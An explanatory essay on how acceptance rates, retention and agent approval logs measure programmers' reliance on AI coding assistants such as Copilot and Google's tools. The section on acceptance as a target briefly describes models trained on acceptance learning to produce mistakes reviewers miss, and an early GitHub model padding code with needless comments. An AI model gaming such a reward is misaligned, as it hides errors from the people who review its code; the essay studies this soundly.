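Logs of everyday phone typing don't show how much accepted text people later delete, but the makers of coding assistants have measured this for thousands of programmers. An assistant such as GitHub's Copilot shows grey text ahead of the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. A suggestion can be the end of a line or a whole function. Code stays open for much longer than a text message, so the software has time to record what happens to the accepted text.

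### Google's share of code written by AI

Google has published the share of its programmers' code that comes from accepted AI suggestions several times. Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022), in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, put it at 2.6% for single-line suggestions, plus 0.6% for longer ones. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that it had reached 50%. They divided accepted characters by accepted plus typed characters, which leaves out pasted text.

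*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) includes most pasted text in the denominator, leaving out only whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. Over four weeks in March 2025, the share was 28.7% by this definition and 70.6% when all pasted text was excluded.

| Period | Share of code from AI | Pasted text in the denominator | Acceptance rate |
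|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.6% | Not stated | 25% |
| 2024 | 50% | No | 37% |
| March 2025 | 70.6% | No | 45% |
| March 2025 | 28.7% | Most of it | 45% |
| April 2026 | 75% | Not stated | Not stated |

With pasted text left out in both years, AI's share at Google rose by about 20 percentage points from 2024 to 2025. Comparing the 50% from 2024 with the 28.7% from 2025 would misleadingly suggest that Google's programmers had begun to rely less on AI.

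The two figures for March 2025 also reveal how much the programmers pasted. If *A* is the number of accepted characters, *T* the number typed and *P* the number pasted, then

*A* / (*A* + *T*) = 0.706

*A* / (*A* + *T* + *P*) = 0.287

Of every 1,000 characters counted, about 287 therefore came from suggestions, 120 from typing and 593 from pasting. In the phone log that gave the 37.3% acceptance share, pasting supplied under 3% of the text, so counting it or not made little difference. For Google's programmers, excluding pasted text more than doubles the share that came from suggestions.

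As on phones, a measure of reliance on suggestions should probably exclude pasted text, even though some of it may come from a chatbot. Neither figure describes the finished program, since both include accepted characters that the programmer later deleted.

The share also grew at least elevenfold between 2022 and March 2025, while the acceptance rate rose only from 25% to 45%. The average accepted suggestion grew from 21 to 62 characters over the same period. Most of the share's growth therefore seems to come from longer and more frequent suggestions, and less of it from programmers accepting a larger proportion of them.

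It is less clear how Google counted its latest figure. In April 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives earlier values of 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, and Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) gives about 30% for 2025. The 25% is half of what Chandra and Tabachnyk reported for the same year, and the 30% is close to the 28.7% that includes pasted text. Pichai's series may therefore have started with pasted text in the denominator. By 2026, however, he was describing engineers who supervised agents, which can write whole files without anyone pressing Tab to accept a suggestion.

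EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's 75% figure with a survey in which programmers and their managers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. The article warns against averaging such numbers because they come from different groups and are based on different definitions. Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026) reports that Pichai has since said the share is no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality.

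### Does a rising acceptance rate mean more trust?

In its guide to Copilot's usage dashboard, GitHub writes that a rise in the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept, "suggests increasing trust and usefulness". Its advice for companies trying out Copilot likewise treats the rate as a reflection of "relevance and trust". Both descriptions combine programmers' trust with the quality of the suggestions. If Copilot improves, the rate can rise in the same way without programmers changing their standards for accepting code. GitHub also recommends looking at surveys and other feedback.

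Some of the best evidence for the trust explanation comes from Google. About 8% of its model's suggestions in the language Go looked right but didn't compile, meaning that the computer couldn't turn them into a working program. Tabachnyk and Nikolov added an automatic check that removed 80% of these. In the first six weeks, the acceptance rate for single-line suggestions rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, compared with 1.3 times in languages without the check. They presume that users came to trust the suggestions more.

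The arithmetic gives this some support. Removing 80% of the faulty 8% takes away 6.4 suggestions in every 100, which would raise the acceptance rate by only about 7% even if programmers had always rejected them. Something else must explain most of the increase, and programmers may well have started to read suggestions they used to ignore. But Google didn't assign the check to languages at random, and acceptance also rose in the other languages, so it was growing for other reasons too. If trust did increase, the increase was justified, because the suggestions had become more reliable.

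Acceptance can also rise because suggestions arrive sooner. Google's assistant used to request a new suggestion after every keystroke, and the programmer had often typed on before it arrived. Tabachnyk and colleagues made the software reuse earlier suggestions that still fit. If the assistant has offered "Build" after "B", it keeps offering "Build" after "Bu" instead of switching to "Bundle". This change raised the acceptance rate by 17% and the share of code from AI by 41%.

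Google also changed how its editor displays larger edits, which programmers request by describing the change they want. The new display highlights only the lines that differ and labels lines that have moved without changing. In an A/B test, programmers spent 7% less time reviewing each edit and accepted 2.2% more of them, or 4.5% more when the edits were large. The clearer display may have helped programmers recognise good edits faster, or it may have made them feel they had seen enough, so that they accepted more bad ones. To decide between these explanations, Google would need to know which accepted edits were wrong.

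### How long accepted code survives

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users to four weeks of their usage data. They recorded whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code after set intervals, and counted it as "mostly unchanged" if edits amounted to less than a third of its length.

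| Time since acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

Ziegler and colleagues found that after ten minutes, the average user had changed 54% of the suggestions they accepted, but had changed only 24% of them heavily. Both percentages are averages of individual users' rates. They are points on a retention curve, though the researchers counted suggestions, while the phone formula uses characters. About two-thirds of the suggestions changed within ten minutes had already been changed within 30 seconds.

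The programmers also rated 12 statements about their productivity, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". Their average rating had a correlation of 0.24 with their acceptance rate. People who kept more of what they accepted didn't feel noticeably more productive. The correlation between the average rating and the proportion of accepted suggestions still unchanged was 0.06 at 30 seconds and zero at ten minutes.

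This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, but their explanation is sensible. A suggestion the programmer can adapt may help her more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes, so heavy editing can follow a good decision to accept. Phone users do something similar when they tap "selected" to get "select", although a programmer may not know in advance which parts she will change.

The correlation of 0.24 is also weak evidence that acceptance reflects an attitude. The acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity, and perceived productivity isn't the same as trust. Ziegler and colleagues point out that someone with a faulty Tab key might accept 80% of suggestions by accident without being any more productive.

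Their data also complicate comparisons of one person over time. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during typical working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The person's routine mattered more than the day itself, since people who normally worked on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they worked at a weekend. This was probably because they were working on something different, rather than because they trusted Copilot less.

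GitHub now treats survival as a measure of success. In 2025, GitHub announced a new model with 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and a 12% higher acceptance rate. It takes the 20% to mean that more of each suggestion stays in the final code, but the total depends on four things:

retained characters = suggestions shown × acceptance rate × average length accepted × retention

If the acceptance rate grew by 12%, the other three factors together grew by a factor of 1.20 / 1.12, or about 7%. If Copilot showed the same number of suggestions but the accepted ones were 10% longer, retention would have fallen by almost 3%, even though the headline figure rose by 20%. A company that wants to know whether people delete less of what they accept should report retention separately.

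### Accepting code in order to read it

The most direct evidence about checking comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 21 programmers each spent up to 20 minutes on a task with Copilot, such as finding and plotting the two most closely related columns in a dataset. Immediately afterwards, they watched recordings of their screens, which software had split wherever a suggestion appeared or the programmer responded to one. They labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, giving 3,137 labels in total.

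On average, participants spent 22.4% of the session checking suggestions, more than on any other activity. Writing new code came second at about 14%. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. An ordinary log would contain little of this, because most of it happens between recorded events. It would show that participants accepted 34% of 1,024 suggestions, with individual rates ranging from 14% to 61%.

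Participants sometimes accepted code before judging it, planning to read it properly afterwards. They labelled 61 segments this way. One reason was that Copilot displayed suggestions in plain grey, while accepted code got colours that made its structure easier to follow. Another was that Copilot often suggested a function one line at a time. An early line might refer to something defined only in a later suggestion, so participants had to accept several lines before they could judge any of them.

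The usual measure of checking time starts when a suggestion appears and stops when the programmer accepts it. Mozannar and colleagues add the checking that continues afterwards:

checking time = time before acceptance + checking time immediately after acceptance

For suggestions that participants accepted in order to check later, including the time spent checking after acceptance raises the average checking time from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds and the median from 1.99 to 6.48. Participants also rechecked 19% of the suggestions they had checked before accepting, which raises the average for that group from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds. A log that recorded checking time only up to acceptance would make these programmers seem much less careful than they were.

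The correction is incomplete, because participants checked immediately after only 53% of the acceptances they had labelled as deferred. In the other cases they may have checked a few minutes later, found the problem when they ran the program, or forgotten to check. Mozannar and colleagues also recommend counting the suggestions that survive for a period such as ten minutes, since people who accept code to read it inflate the acceptance rate. This count excludes code that someone checked and rejected after accepting it, but still treats wrong code that nobody checked as a success.

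Deferred checking also affects later editing. Participants edited 18% of the accepted suggestions they had checked beforehand and 53% of those they had put off checking. At these rates, if two programmers each accepted 100 suggestions, one who always checked first would edit 18 and one who always checked later would edit 53. Under the proposed measure, the first programmer would get the overreliance warning despite having checked every suggestion before accepting it. Ruth's later deletion rate is low in the probability model for the same reason.

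These percentages come from a small number of suggestions, and the labels could exaggerate the difference because participants chose them while watching what happened next. Someone who saw herself rewriting a suggestion may have been more likely to say she had put off judging it. The study also didn't establish which suggestions were wrong, so we can't tell how many errors each kind of checking missed.

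A later paper, *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), used the same labels to predict whether a participant would accept a suggestion. A model given only the log was right 61.9% of the time. With the participant's own label for what they were doing, it was right 83.6% of the time. Part of this gain comes from how the labels are defined, because "deferring thought" means accepting a suggestion without fully checking it. Still, acceptance clearly depends on what the programmer is doing. While writing instructions to get a better suggestion, participants accepted only 10.7% of the suggestions that appeared, perhaps because they wanted to finish the instruction first.

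### Acceptance as a target

The acceptance rate becomes even harder to interpret once a company tries to increase it. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a developer could raise it simply by splitting suggestions in half. Suppose programmers accept 27 of 100 suggestions. Now suppose the assistant shows the first half of each suggestion, and shows the second half only if the programmer accepts the first. If programmers accept the same 27 suggestions in full, they accept 54 of the 127 halves shown. The acceptance rate rises from 27% to 42.5% even though the code is the same.

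Hiding suggestions can have a similar effect. Mozannar and colleagues set out a rule for when an assistant should show one. If showing it costs the programmer time to check and time to wait, the chance of acceptance should be at least

*p*\* = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after rejection − editing time after acceptance)

For example, if checking takes 4 seconds, waiting takes 1, writing the code by hand takes 30 and editing the suggestion takes 5, then *p*\* is 5 / 25, or 20%. The assistant should hide any suggestion that the programmer is less than 20% likely to accept. These times are hard to predict. The best model for checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so the researchers decided which suggestions to hide based only on the predicted chance of acceptance.

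They tested this on records from 535 programmers at Microsoft. In the test data, programmers had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. The model could hide 52.9% of all suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. The paper calculates that hiding them would have raised the acceptance rate to 45.6%, but this is too high. Of every 100 suggestions, the model hides 52.9, including 4.6 that programmers had accepted. That leaves 17.9 acceptances among the 47.1 suggestions still shown, or 38%.

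Even at 38%, the acceptance rate in this calculation rises by more than two-thirds, although programmers accept fewer suggestions than before and their trust has not changed. GitHub has built a simpler version of the filter into Copilot, so a company whose acceptance rate rose after the update could easily have mistaken the filter's effect for growing trust among its staff.

Predicted acceptance can also be a poor way to choose between suggestions. A programmer is more likely to accept a one-line suggestion than a seven-line one, because less can be wrong with it. If each line has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all seven are right only 48% of the time. An assistant that always shows the suggestion most likely to be accepted may therefore offer part of a function when it could have offered all of it.

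Mozannar and colleagues tested this with 164 Python problems that had known solutions. They cut each solution at every possible point, from its first word or symbol to the full text, and asked a model trained on Copilot's acceptance records to choose the best piece. Ideally, it would have chosen the full solution. When the model had seen one to three lines of the solution, it chose a piece from the first fifth of the code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it chose just the first word or symbol.

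All the pieces came from correct solutions, so the loss is in usefulness, not accuracy. The model had also learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short, and no programmers used the pieces it chose. But GitHub had the same problem with its product. The original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which GitHub found could favour many short, simple suggestions. When GitHub later trained a model with rewards for other qualities, an early version overcorrected and padded its code with unnecessary comments.

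The more serious problem for overreliance is that rewarding acceptance reinforces convincing mistakes as much as correct code. If programmers reject the errors they notice, a model trained on their decisions learns to avoid those errors but not the ones they miss. The acceptance rate would rise and later deletion would fall, while the remaining errors would be harder to find. Rewarding retained characters helps only if someone finds the error before the measurement ends. GitHub reduces this risk by also inserting suggestions into existing projects and running the projects' tests.

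### From words to code and paragraphs

Checking a suggested line of code takes more thought than recognising a word like "station" when typing, because the line specifies what the computer should do. Suppose a programmer wants an app to list every train that leaves at 18:00 or later, and the assistant suggests the condition "departure > 18:00". The condition has no typos and the app runs normally, but the list leaves out the train at exactly 18:00 because the condition should use "≥". Someone who only confirms that the line is about departures after six could easily miss this.

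Checking therefore means different things for different kinds of text:

| Accepted text | What the person has to check | Can a computer help? |
|---|---|---|
| A word she had in mind | Whether it is the same word | Rarely |
| A meeting time | Whether it matches the plan | Only with access to the plan |
| A line of code | What it does in every relevant case | Often, by running tests |
| A paragraph of facts | Whether each statement is true | Sometimes, by finding sources |

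A later deletion is more informative in code because code can be run. If a test with an 18:00 train fails and the programmer then changes ">" to "≥", the record contains evidence of an error as well as a change. A phone log has no such evidence, because a message with the wrong time sends normally. Researchers could link accepted characters to failed tests and later bug reports to estimate how much wrong code people accept and keep. This is close to the measure of uncorrected errors that a keyboard log lacks. The estimate would still be too low, since tests find only the errors that someone thought to test for.

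Measured retention also depends on how long researchers track the accepted code. A programmer may discover an error in a suggestion weeks after accepting it, long after Ziegler and colleagues' ten-minute limit. A longer period catches more of these errors, but it also includes more edits that other people make for unrelated reasons.

The retention figures for code don't carry over well to phones. The average Copilot user changed 36% of accepted suggestions within 30 seconds, whereas participants in Alharbi and colleagues' typing experiment later changed only 1.6% of the suggested words they picked. Code suggestions are longer, a single edit is enough to count a whole function as changed, and the people in the typing experiment were only copying text, so these figures don't show that programmers check suggestions more than 20 times as carefully.

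Deferred checking probably also happens with longer suggestions on phones. A writer who accepts a grey phrase one word at a time may want to see the rest before judging it, just as a programmer accepts several lines to see the function. If she then deletes the end of the phrase, that deletion is part of her first check. Deferred checking is unlikely with single words, because she can read the whole suggestion before she taps.

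Retention is hardest to interpret when an assistant suggests whole paragraphs. If it suggests "The station reopened in 2019 after a two-year closure", the writer can understand the sentence immediately and still not know whether it is true. She can't test it by running it, as she could with code, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. She may edit the style but leave a wrong year in place, and her edits would lower retention and make her look careful. A study of long suggestions should therefore record which facts people check and correct, as well as how many characters they change.

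### Agents that write whole programs

An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and testing the result. The user describes what she wants and may never see individual suggestions. GitHub's dashboard gives an acceptance rate for ordinary suggestions, but for agents GitHub advises companies to watch how many people use them. GitHub also compares heavier and lighter Copilot users by the number of code changes they complete each month, and warns that the two groups may differ in other ways. These figures measure use and output, so they don't show whether anyone checked the code.

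Two measures look like natural replacements for acceptance and later deletion. Many agents ask permission before they take certain actions, and the user can approve each one or allow them to go ahead automatically. She can also stop an agent while it is working. This suggests the following definitions:

automatic approval share = actions that go ahead without a separate decision / all actions

interruption rate = tasks the user stops or redirects / all tasks

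Automatic approval is more like autocorrect than like an accepted suggestion. When a programmer turns it on, she makes one decision about actions the agent hasn't yet proposed, and the agent then changes her files unless she steps in. A high share of automatic approval may show that she is willing to let the agent work alone, but it can't show that she has judged and accepted each action.

Automatic approval may also be a reasonable way to save time. Suppose it takes five seconds to read and approve an action, and one action in 500 would do harm. By the rule for worthwhile checking, approving each action by hand is worthwhile only if a harmful one would lose the user more than 5 / 0.002 = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes. It makes sense to let the agent continue on a practice copy of a project that the user can restore in a minute, but to read every command if the agent could delete a company's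 customer records. The same person could sensibly approve nearly all actions automatically on the first project and almost none on the second.

Interruptions are as ambiguous as deletions. A user may stop an agent because it has made a mistake, it is slow, or she has thought of a better plan. How often she interrupts also depends on how she approves actions. If she reads each action before approving it, she can refuse a bad one and has little reason to interrupt, but if she lets the agent act automatically, interrupting is her main way to correct it during the task.

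For example, four people each give an agent 100 tasks, and it goes wrong in ten of them:

| How the person supervises | Automatic approval share | Tasks interrupted | Faulty results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann reads every action and refuses the bad ones in eight tasks | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| Ben watches the agent work and stops it in eight tasks | 100% | 8 | 2 |
| Cara tests the finished code and rejects it in eight tasks | 100% | 0 | 2 |
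| Dan accepts everything without checking | 100% | 0 | 10 |

Ann, Ben and Cara catch the same number of faults at different stages. Cara and Dan score the same on both measures, although Dan keeps five times as many faulty results. If Ann gained experience and began to work like Ben, she would only be moving her checking to a later stage, but her automatic approvals and her interruptions would both rise. Someone who treated approvals as acceptance and interruptions as deletion would wrongly conclude that she had become both more trusting and more careful.

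To distinguish Cara from Dan, the record has to continue until the user decides what to do with the finished code, and include whether they ran tests, which parts they changed and whether they rejected the result. The final approval alone isn't enough, because if a company requires an engineer to approve all new code, then engineers have approved 100% of the code in its products, whether they studied each change or glanced at it. The changes they rejected or sent back would be more informative, especially if the company also knew how many approved changes later turned out to be faulty.
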